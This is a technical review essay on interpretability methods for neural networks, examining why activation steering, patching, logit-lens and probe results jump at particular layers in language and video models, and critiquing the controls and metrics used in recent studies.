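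This can create a false trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors and a fixed coefficient, larger models looked steadily easier to steer. But the raw vectors' lengths ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. Correcting the units, the metric, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the trend. The corrected data are still consistent with a moderate upward slope, so model size may still make a difference.

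Strength also can't explain all of their results, because the steering effect still rose with depth and peaked in late layers at norm-relative strengths. Steering worked best at about 80% of the model's depth in every Qwen3 model. At any one layer, more strength helped up to a point and then hurt. A sweep with a single coefficient may therefore test one layer near its best strength and the next well past it.

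Norm-relative scaling doesn't make layers fully comparable either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales the steering vector by the activation norm at each layer. In the smaller of its two models, the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient added a vector about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. Steering collapsed at that layer, which the paper attributes to the larger vector.

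It is safer to try a range of steering strengths at every layer and count only coherent outputs. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese on 200 school science questions. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese on 98% of questions and lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. Across 20 combinations of model and steering direction, sufficiently strong steering at late layers always made generation break down, typically from about 75% of the depth onward. Many steering curves are also high at those layers, so scoring only the output language could count a breakdown as successful control.

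If steering fails at every strength in an early layer but succeeds with coherent output in a later one, unequal strength is an unlikely explanation for the jump. The early failure could still come from a poor steering direction.

### Windows and corrupted inputs

Patching experiments often copy the output of one component, such as an MLP, instead of the whole residual-stream vector. A single MLP contributes only part of the stream, so some researchers patch a sliding window of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that these windows gave more pronounced peaks than summing the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A window can push the output over a threshold that no layer in it would reach alone. It also makes the location less precise, because if only layer 16 matters, all five of the five-layer windows that contain it will show an effect.

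Steering has the same problem. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) adds vectors across blocks of 15 layers. One block covers more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers. The successes are evidence that the vectors affect the answer, but they can't show at which layer the effect starts.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and corrupted the subject in two ways. One added heavy random noise to its embeddings, as in causal tracing, and the other swapped in a different subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly showed with the swap. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise produces internal states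 that don't occur on ordinary text, and they recommend swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the swap gave the sharper result.

Even a well-chosen swap tests only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre traces the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation traces the language. Patching success could jump at different layers in the two cases, and neither jump would show when the model "knows the answer" in general.

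### What averaging hides

Averaging over prompts can hide jumps as well as create them. Suppose ten prompts each switch from failure to success at a different layer from 11 to 20. The average success rate rises gradually, by 0.1 per layer, even though each prompt changed abruptly.

The opposite happens with the steady half-logit gains in the table. If all prompts start with nearly the same gap, they cross zero at nearly the same layer and the average success rate jumps. If their starting gaps vary by 4 logits, the crossings spread over about 8 layers. The steepness of the average depends on how similar the prompts are, so a researcher who uses one narrow template will tend to get a steeper curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that pooling easy and hard examples can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows separately. Plotting the logit difference for each prompt distinguishes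 these cases.

### Controls that caught problems

A random vector of the same length tests whether the direction of an edit matters. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav's language vector produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. But some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably from Chinese to English under random vectors, so researchers have to run the control on each model.

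Song and colleagues found that large enough random vectors could also succeed at edits that can work by destroying something, such as changing a count from 1 to 0 or an answer from "yes" to "no". They therefore didn't use their own vectors at any coefficient where random ones began to work. Beating a random vector shows that the direction matters, but not that the model had already computed the variable at that layer. In the XOR network, for example, a vector taken from layer 2 also works at layer 1.

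Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding check for patching in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*. They studied maths problems that models solved when the text was clean but failed when it contained typos or similar noise. Before trusting a single-layer curve, they copied the clean states into the noisy run at all layers and required at least 80% of the failures to recover.

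| Model | Recovery with all layers patched |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

A complete and correct copy should recover every example, since it recreates the clean run. Mismatched positions may explain any failures, because typos can change how many tokens a word takes up, but the study doesn't establish the cause. A low score at one layer is at least some evidence about that layer if the model passes this check, but it may come from the procedure if the model fails.

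Passing is not enough by itself, either. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching in random noise "recovered" 20.5% of the failures, and patching the worst single layer did barely better, at 26.2%. Patching the best layer recovered 82.1%.

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then copied states from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was close to 1 at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one class of questions. Marín thinks this happened because misaligned layer numbering in the code injected nearly finished states at every layer, and excludes the model from the results. This explanation has not yet been tested with a corrected run.

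Marín also argues that a valid patch could not succeed at the first layer, but in this design it should. The two runs differ only in their last token, so in a left-to-right model all earlier positions have identical states. If the patch replaces the state at the last token, it recreates the right-answer run, and recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. By this standard the 1.38 is wrong, but so are the averages of about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.2 in Mistral 7B, which Marín accepts as valid. Those two results are poor evidence that no single layer carries the answer. Working out the recovery a correct patch must give would have exposed the problem before anyone interpreted the curves.

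Some patches fail because they break the model, and such a failure does not show whether the information was there. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answered correctly in a plainer one. Copying whole layers from the plain format into the question-and-answer format produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, but the same patch at layers 9 and 11 did not.

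The 1,000 trials repeated one question with random sampling turned off, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. Of five number pairs that Sandoval tested, only one other showed the error, and the repair failed on it. Even so, the whole-layer patch failed at the same layer where a smaller patch worked. If a researcher had scored the gibberish as wrong answers, the curve would have been flat at zero, and the model would have seemed not to know yet at layer 10 which number was bigger.

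## Information that changes form before it can be edited

Some jumps remain after a researcher has ruled out scoring, edit strength and bugs as causes. One explanation is that the model had the information well before the jump, but in a form that an added vector could not change, as in the XOR network. Steering would then start to work once later layers had rewritten the answer along directions that the output projection turns into the right token. Billa, whose experiments on Gemma-2-2B supplied several of the earlier examples, makes the most detailed case for this explanation.

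### A gap between the probe and the lens

Billa used five families of prompts, all with one-token answers. Besides sums and geography, they include sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word transformations ("The opposite of hot is") and analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to"). At each layer, Billa's study compares the logit lens with a nonlinear probe. The probe is a small network f, with one hidden layer of 512 units, that learns a correction to the activation before the model's own last step:

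probe(h_l) = W_U · norm(h_l + f(h_l))

If f always returned zero, the probe would be the logit lens. Training on 80% of a family's prompts teaches f to produce the correct answer, whether or not the model itself gets it right.

The lens got no answers right through layer 15 in any family, and most of its improvement came between layers 18 and 24. The probe often succeeded much earlier, and was already above 90% for sequences at layer 5. Billa defines the crystallization gap as the number of layers from where the probe first passes 50% to where the lens first passes 10%.

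| Family | Probe passes 50% | Lens passes 10% | Gap | Probe's best accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | layer 1 | layer 19 | 18 | 95.4% | 77.8% |
| Geography | layer 7 | layer 22 | 15 | 100% | 60.1% |
| Arithmetic | layer 11 | layer 21 | 10 | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Word transformation | layer 19 | layer 18 | −1 | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Analogy | layer 20 | layer 17 | −3 | 62.9% | 71.6% |

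The contrast is easy to see in the sums. Over the layers where the lens jumps, the probe's accuracy hardly moves:

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.264 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.850 |

Billa divides layers into three regimes on this basis:

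- Where the probe fails, the answer is not yet in the residual stream, and no steering method should work.
- Where the probe succeeds and the lens fails, the answer is there but is not output-aligned. Difference-of-means steering should fail, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- Where the lens succeeds, difference-of-means steering should work.

The steering results fit this scheme. At layer 13, the difference-of-means vector changed the target's probability by at most 0.006 in any family. At the layer where the lens was most accurate, it raised the probability by 0.16 for sequences, 0.39 for word transformations, 0.19 for analogies and 0.24 for sums. Geography was the exception, because the lens was most accurate at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, and steering worked best at layer 22. In the test that moved Big Ben to Paris, the lens decoded 20% of the answers at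 layer 22 and none at layer 13.

These tests added the raw difference vector, so ruling out a simple lack of strength would require trying stronger pushes at layer 13. Billa found the late rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two non-transformer models, so it is not specific to Gemma.

### Why alignment with the output would matter

Billa explains the late success of steering with a short calculation. Let C be the model's last step, so that C(h) = W_U · norm(h) gives the logits. If C is roughly linear, then

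C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

and steering adds C(d) to the logits. The target gains on its competitors if C(d) gives it a higher score than it gives them. If C(d) favours unrelated tokens, the vector will not help, however well it separates the two groups of prompts. The lens applies the same C to the activation, which is why its accuracy should predict where steering works.

The normalisation is not linear, because it divides a vector by its own root-mean-square size. Taking this into account gives an exact formula for the kind of normalisation these models use:

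C(h + d) = [rms(h) / rms(h + d)] · C(h) + [rms(d) / rms(h + d)] · C(d)

If d is a tenth as long as h and roughly perpendicular to it, C(d) gets a weight of about 0.1 instead of 1. This shrinks the effect but does not change which tokens C(d) favours, so the argument still holds.

The layers that C leaves out are a bigger problem. When a researcher adds d at layer l, the final state changes by

change in h_L = d + changes in the outputs of layers l+1 to L

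and the calculation covers only d. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, three layers are still to come, and ignoring them may be tolerable. At layer 13 there are twelve. On an ordinary prompt about Paris, those twelve layers turn the state at layer 13 into the word "Paris". The calculation shows why a vector from layer 13 has no direct effect on the output, but not why the twelve layers fail to convert it too.

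Later layers might fail to use an edit because they need the information in a nonlinear form, or because they erase the edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) supports the second explanation. Steering had no effect on behaviour at a layer where linear probes were close to their best, and the edit faded within a few layers. But a vector added far from the output can still affect later layers. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, steering for sentiment works best in the middle layers and weakens toward the end.

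Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, bring the remaining layers back in. They replace C with the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in every output logit for a small change in the activation on one particular prompt. Adding a small vector v then changes the logits by about J·v. If a concept corresponds to a set of tokens with total probability P, the effect on P is a product of three factors:

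change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how strongly v moves the output overall, and is the standard deviation of J·v over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), so it is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between J·v and membership in the concept's set of tokens. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity cut the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could even suppress the concept.

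Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family. Both rise with depth, but a pooled correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number. Sensitivity to small random nudges, which contains no information about the concept, predicted steering about as well. It tracked steering more closely than the lens did in three of the five families, with a correlation of −0.99 for sums. Some of the layer effect may therefore come from how later layers respond to any edit.

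Billa also tested which concepts can be steered, using 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "he" and "she". The lens's peak accuracy correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never reads, which can hardly be steered either. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

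Lens accuracy may not measure alignment here, though. The two answers are equally common in each set, so a lens that gave the same answer to every prompt would score 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, no set scored above 49.5%, so these scores don't show that the lens could tell the two answers apart. They may reflect only how readily the model produces either word in that context, which would be responsiveness. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens reached about 70% on continents, so it must have distinguished those answers at least some of the time.

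Billa discusses two exceptions. For parity, the lens was right on 27% of prompts, but steering toward "odd" did almost nothing. C(d) ranked "odd" behind more than 13,000 other tokens, so it predicted the failure even though the lens did not. For gender, the lens scored 50% and steering toward "she" raised its probability by only 0.012, although another table in the paper gives a maximum of 0.151. Billa attributes the small increase to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room. But √(P(1 − P)) is largest at P = 0.5, so 0.4 is close to the best starting point for a small edit, and something else must have kept the effect low.

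### What the probe may have worked out itself

The crystallization gap depends as much on the probe as on the lens. On geography, the probe was right every time, even on the 40% of prompts Gemma gets wrong. Gemma may represent the right country internally but fail to output it. But the probe could also have learned the answers during training. "Spanish", for example, is the answer to 56 of the 564 prompts, and a probe that can detect the country in a prompt only needs to learn which countries have "Spanish" as their answer.

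In the sequence prompts, attention may already have copied "Wednesday" to the comma after it by layer 1. To predict the next item, the probe then only has to learn that Thursday follows Wednesday, and likewise for the other days, the months and the letters of the alphabet. There are 45 such pairs and 433 prompts to learn them from. Probe accuracy above 50% at layer 1 is therefore good evidence that the last item has reached the final position, but poor evidence that Gemma has computed the next one.

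The same suspicion applies to all three families with a gap, because the probe is more accurate than the model in each, by 18 to 40 percentage points. In the two families without a gap, the probe's accuracy is close to the model's or below it. The families also differ in how often answers repeat. For steering, Billa chose a frequent answer in each family, but that answer was correct for only 4 of 506 prompts in word transformation ("thin") and 3 of 348 in analogy ("dark"). A probe can't learn the opposites of hundreds of words from so few repetitions, so it has to rely on what the model has already computed. The length of the gap may largely reflect how easy the answers are to learn.

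A better test would be to train the probe to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong. If a probe on an early layer could predict Gemma's particular mistakes on new countries, it would be less likely to have learned the geography by itself.

The strong reading, that the jump marks where the model first computes the answer, is most plausible for word transformation and analogy. In these tasks the probe did not reach 50% until layer 19 or 20, by which point the lens had passed 10%. Billa concludes that these answers are aligned with the output from the start. But the negative gaps come from using different thresholds for the probe and the lens. With f set to zero the probe equals the lens, so a well-trained probe should never do worse than the lens, and if both had the same threshold, the probe should reach it no later.

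The evidence for the strong reading is also weak. If a probe fails because it has too few examples, that does not show that the answer is missing. The paper's results are also inconsistent. Probe accuracy at layer 15 is above 70% in all five families according to the text, but the maximum accuracies for these two families are 65% and 63% in the tables. With only 4 and 3 prompts for the target answer, the steering vectors are also likely to be noisy.

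### Is the early form nonlinear?

Billa describes the answer in the early layers as nonlinearly encoded, but in the same paper a logistic regression probe, which is linear, scored above 93% at every layer from 0 to 25 in all five families. Steering at early layers had no effect. If a linear probe can read the answer at layer 0, the late jump in steering can't mark when the answer becomes linearly readable. It would have to mark alignment with the output or some other late change.

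How much the 93% shows depends on the two groups that the probe had to separate, presumably prompts with the target answer and all the others. The groups are very unequal:

| Family | Target prompts | Other prompts | Accuracy of always guessing "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 546 | 88.1% |
| Geography | 56 | 508 | 90.1% |
| Sequence | 10 | 423 | 97.7% |
| Word transformation | 4 | 502 | 99.2% |
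| Analogy | 3 | 345 | 99.1% |

On this reading, 93% accuracy beats a constant guess only for sums and geography, and only slightly. Steering at the probe's best layer also worked better than the paper suggests. It achieved 0.113 of a possible 0.130 for sums and 0.034 of a possible 0.084 for geography. It failed almost completely only for sequences, where the high rate of "other" makes the probe's accuracy hardest to interpret. A score that corrects for the unequal groups would make the comparison more convincing.

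The tuned lens is further evidence that a linear correction can recover some of the answers. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. Across families, it moved the onset 2 to 5 layers earlier but did not close the gap, and Billa interprets the remaining gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tuned lens was trained on general text and the nonlinear probe was trained on the answers themselves. Replacing f with a linear map and training it on the same prompts would isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

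Whether information looks nonlinear also depends on which variable a researcher looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a model trained on the board game Othello. The model stored whose stone was whose linearly, and linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Researchers had first used linear probes for black and white stones, which did badly and made the code seem nonlinear. Because the players take turns, a stone's colour is an XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. An answer like "Thursday" may look nonlinear at layer 5 for the same reason, if the model has stored the information needed to compute it but has not yet combined that information.

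If the early layers differed from the output only in their coordinates, one fixed matrix per layer could translate between them. The Jacobian lens tries roughly this, using an average over many prompts. In *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are small and old, and the method of calculation may partly explain the result. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) got clearer early readings in *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* by changing how errors propagate when they compute the Jacobian.

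Shafran and Geva give a reason to doubt that any fixed translation would be enough. For each prompt, they calculated the direction that would most increase a concept's probability. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept on different prompts were nearly perpendicular, and a direction taken from one prompt kept less than a tenth of its alignment when used on another. Even in late layers, it kept at most 40%. A difference-of-means vector applies one direction to every prompt, so this variation could explain much of its failure in early layers. If so, later layers would respond to an edit at layer 13, but the edit needed would differ from prompt to prompt.

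Part of the failure comes from how researchers choose the direction. Shafran and Geva retrained linear probes to use only the 128 directions to which the rest of the model was most sensitive. Median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, with the clearest gains in early and middle layers. The probes' accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The model's sensitivities had not changed, so the ordinary probes must have been detecting the concept partly from directions that later layers barely use. But the new probes often did only about as well as difference-of-means vectors, so the method is unlikely to help where a difference-of-means vector already fails.

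### Nonlinear edits in BERT

If the early form is nonlinear, a nonlinear edit should work where a linear one fails. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared linear and nonlinear edits in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to be "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The researchers edited the vector at the blank to make it encode a plural subject.

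The nonlinear edits used a small neural probe for the subject's number. They changed the activation step by step, within a fixed limit, in whichever direction made the probe more confident that the subject was plural. The linear edit pushed the activation across the boundaries of several linear classifiers. Canby and colleagues then checked each edit with separate validation probes. An edit is complete if these probes now read "plural", and selective if their reading of the other noun, "keys", stays the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

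reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear edit was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. In the last layer, the linear edit had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. The best nonlinear edit had a reliability of only 0.55, mostly because it also disturbed the reading of the other noun. The ranking of methods at each layer was the same with linear validation probes, so it doesn't depend on validating with a nonlinear probe.

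Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode task-relevant information nonlinearly in early and middle layers and more linearly in late ones. This agrees with Billa's account but provides little evidence about steering, because except in the last layer, the study measured only what other probes read after the edit. It did not run an edited early activation through the rest of BERT to see whether the verb changed. An edit can change what two probes read without changing the model's output, especially if both probes read directions that later layers don't use. Billa's prediction that features from sparse autoencoders should help in the layers where the probe succeeds and the lens fails also remains untested in that study.

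### Facts that appear only at the last layer

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) concludes more broadly that factual knowledge crystallizes abruptly at the end of the network, and calls this late crystallization. For each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Gao looked for the earliest layer at which the logit lens places the first token of the correct answer in its top ten. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of the answers did not reach the top ten before the last layer. The share was lowest in Mistral-7B, at 26.8%, and highest in Pythia-6.9B, at 93.4%.

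The late crystallization count includes both facts that appear only at the last layer and facts that never appear because the model lacks the answer or ranks the misconception higher. Facts that never appear must be fairly common, since Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct option on only 22% of the questions in multiple-choice form. The instruction-tuned version had a late share of 37.3%, less than half the base model's.

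A model can have a high late share because it lacks the ability being tested, as Gao's control task shows. On sentiment classification, the late share was 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as evidence that late crystallization is specific to facts. It was 100% in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, which Gao excludes because they can't do the task without examples. These two models also have the highest late shares on TruthfulQA, so their scores there may partly reflect ignorance. Gao also finds that questions about logical falsehoods crystallize at layer 22 of 28 on average, while every question about history, psychology or weather does so at layer 28. The same doubt applies to this finding, because the method assigns layer 28 to any answer that never appears.

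Gao also used a tuned lens, found a late share of 85.7%, and concluded that the logit lens did not cause the result. The averages suggest that the choice of lens did matter for the remaining answers. The mean onset over all questions was 27.3 with the logit lens and 25.1 with the tuned lens. If about 86% of the answers appear at layer 28 with both lenses, the others must appear around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. Some of these early hits may mean little, because a TruthfulQA answer can begin with an ordinary word such as "The".

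Late crystallization is also a weaker predictor of steering success than the paper claims. Adding contrastive vectors raised multiple-choice accuracy by about a third in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though their late shares differed widely, at 27% and 70%. The gain in Qwen2.5-7B was 15.5%. Three models with this pattern are too few to establish a threshold, and Gao presents the proposed threshold of about 80% as only suggestive.

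### When steering starts to work during training

A similar delay can occur during training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder every 15,000 training steps and briefly fine-tuned each copy on dialogue. They extracted a vector for anger from each copy, added it to ten upper layers, and had ChatGPT rate how angry the replies were. The vector had no notable effect until about 68% through training, when its effect rose sharply, although prompting could make the model express anger well before then.

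The delay varied by emotion. Fear could be steered about as early as anger, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly. She and colleagues suggest that a concept has to become linearly separable before an added vector can control it. Their anger vectors partly support this. The model's activations aligned little with the vectors at any layer before 48% of training, but aligned strongly in the upper layers after 68%.

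The early copies had some way to produce anger, so the jump at 68% does not mark when the model learned what anger is. The jump may partly reflect the method, because She and colleagues used the same steering strength for every copy, although activation lengths can change during training. Their preprint, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that the most effective strength was about 10 for the Crystal models and about 3 for another model, Amber. It also reports that ChatGPT rated each reply against a steered reply from the finished chat model, which was assigned the top score of 10. This could favour later copies, because their replies are likely to be more similar to the reference. Steering each copy at several strengths and rating the replies without a reference would show how much of the delay comes from the model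 rather than the method.

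## Information spread over many directions: motion in video models

Adding a vector can fail even at a layer where a linear probe reads the variable almost perfectly, if the variable is spread over many directions and the vector changes only a few of them. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. In that study, an object's direction of motion became readable about a third of the way through the network. Editing along one probe's directions there did almost nothing, while editing along dozens worked.

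### The Physics Emergence Zone

The study covers two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both are encoders, which turn a video into vectors and generate nothing. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict the vectors of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 was trained to predict the pixels of those parts. In V-JEPA 2, each token covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, so a 16-frame clip becomes 1,568 tokens.

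The test videos came from IntPhys, a benchmark of matched videos that are physically possible or impossible. In an impossible video, an object might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse course. At each layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) and then rose to between 85% and 95% at about one third of the depth. They call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined toward the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

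Probes for counting objects, classifying still images and classifying ordinary video clips showed no such jump, while a probe for shuffled frames did, so the jump isn't a general effect of depth. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that plausibility became readable at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

However, some probes decode plausibility much better than others. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on pairs of nearly identical videos, one plausible and one not. On V-JEPA models, linear probes classified both videos correctly in 43% to 48% of pairs, while probes with their own attention layers did so in 92% to 95%. The jump in Joseph and colleagues' study also appeared with a probe that uses attention. But when they trained a much larger network, a full V-JEPA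 2 predictor, on the output of each layer, it detected impossible events well even from layer 0. They suspect that the predictor did much of the computation itself. Either way, the jump reflects a change in how easily a limited probe can extract the information needed to judge plausibility.

### A zone that includes the first layer

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) used 360 IntPhys videos to look for the same zone in VideoMAE-base, an older 12-layer model. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, used for steering.

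| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 69.8% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 70.1% | 62.1% | 66.0% |

This curve shows no emergence, since layer 0 is only 0.3 percentage points below the peak, far less than the variation between test folds. Alam defines the "emergence zone" as all layers within five points of the best one. Any curve has such a zone, even a flat one, so the term can only mean the layers where the probe performs close to its best. The paper also applies the rule inconsistently. The cutoff should be 65.1%, which would include layers 2, 3 and 11, but the paper counts only layers 0, 1 and 5.

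Even the 69.8% is hard to interpret. With so few videos, the probe sometimes learned the distinction backwards, so when a probe scored below 50%, Alam reported 100% minus its accuracy. A probe that was right 30.2% of the time would therefore appear as 69.8%. Scores below chance are likely if one video of a matched set is in the training data and another is in the test data, because the most similar training example may have the opposite label. Joseph and colleagues split their data by group, which can prevent this.

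Alam then added the layer-5 vector at each layer in turn. It changed the plausibility judgment when added at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11, which Alam takes as evidence that the representation is localized. But the judgment came from the probe at layer 5, and edits at later layers cannot affect an earlier one, so they would have failed whatever the model represented. At layer 5, adding the probe's own weight vector has to raise its score. The success rate was 25% at every layer from 0 to 5 because the probe already called about 75% of the unedited videos impossible, and only the rest could change. The results show that an early edit can reach layer 5, but not where the model represents plausibility or whether it uses that representation.

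### Speed early, direction late

To find out what becomes readable at the transition, Joseph and colleagues made 392 clips of a rolling ball, covering eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. Linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only at the transition.

The starting positions were random, which matters because position can reveal direction. In the test videos of *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), the position at the first time step was enough to work out the direction. A probe on SigLIP, an image model, scored 97.4% on those videos, close to V-JEPA's 98.8%.

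Averaging over tokens might also have hidden direction in the early layers. For a linear probe with weights w and N tokens,

w · (average of h_i) = average of (w · h_i)

so a probe on the averaged activation gives the average of what it would give at each token. Weak signals add up if every token codes direction in the same way, but they can cancel if the code differs from place to place.

In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2-L, probes for direction on single patches improved abruptly between layers 7 and 8, while a probe on averaged patches already did moderately well before this transition and improved gradually. A probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half only after the transition, so the early signals were tied to particular places. Averaging tends to lose such signals, so the early layers may contain more information about direction than the probe on averaged patches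 detected. Direction is therefore present before layer 8, and the jump there marks the point where many patches carry it in a common form.

Joseph and colleagues tested whether the layers at the transition produce that common form. Some attention heads in those layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the researchers blocked nearby attention there and probed again. In the table, a time step is two frames, and an R² below 0 means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average.

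| Blocked attention | Direction, R² | Direction from single patches, R² | Possible or impossible | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 0.30 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches or 1 time step away | 0.14 | below 0 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

This is the best evidence that the transition layers compute something. The residual stream carries earlier results past these layers, so if direction had already been in its later form before them, much of it should have survived the block. Image scores barely changed under the combined block, so it did not simply break the model. Retraining the probes on the altered activations, to see whether direction was gone or had only moved, would strengthen the case, as would blocking the same amount of attention in other layers.

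Joseph and colleagues also conclude that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility to about chance but left direction at 0.83, while the combined block nearly eliminated direction and left plausibility at 61.7%.

### Why one vector can't turn an angle

At layer 8, many units in the MLP respond to direction θ along a smooth curve:

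activation = β_0 + β_cos · cos θ + β_sin · sin θ

Each unit responds most strongly to one direction of motion, and the preferred directions of different units cover the full circle. A set of units like this is called a circular code. At layer 0, the preferred directions were disorganised.

The simplest circular code has two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). Turning the ball's direction by 90 degrees then takes a different vector for each starting direction:

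| Start | End | Vector to add |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | Up (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Up (0, 1) | Left (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Left (−1, 0) | Down (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Down (0, −1) | Right (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The four vectors sum to zero, so a difference-of-means vector for "turned by 90 degrees" would be zero, as in the XOR network. Here, however, a linear probe decodes direction perfectly.

Steering every clip to the same direction is easier. Adding α·(0, 1) to a rightward clip gives (1, α), which points 45 degrees above horizontal at α = 1 and 84 degrees above it at α = 10. A large enough α brings almost any clip close to "up", but at α = 10 the activation is about ten times its normal length, which later layers may not handle well.

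Language models arrange the days of the week in a similar ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day's average to another's. The model's answers passed through the days in order when the activations moved along the ring, but jumped between non-neighbouring days when they moved along a straight line. Both paths end at the same point, so a straight line chosen for a particular pair of days is enough if only the final answer matters.

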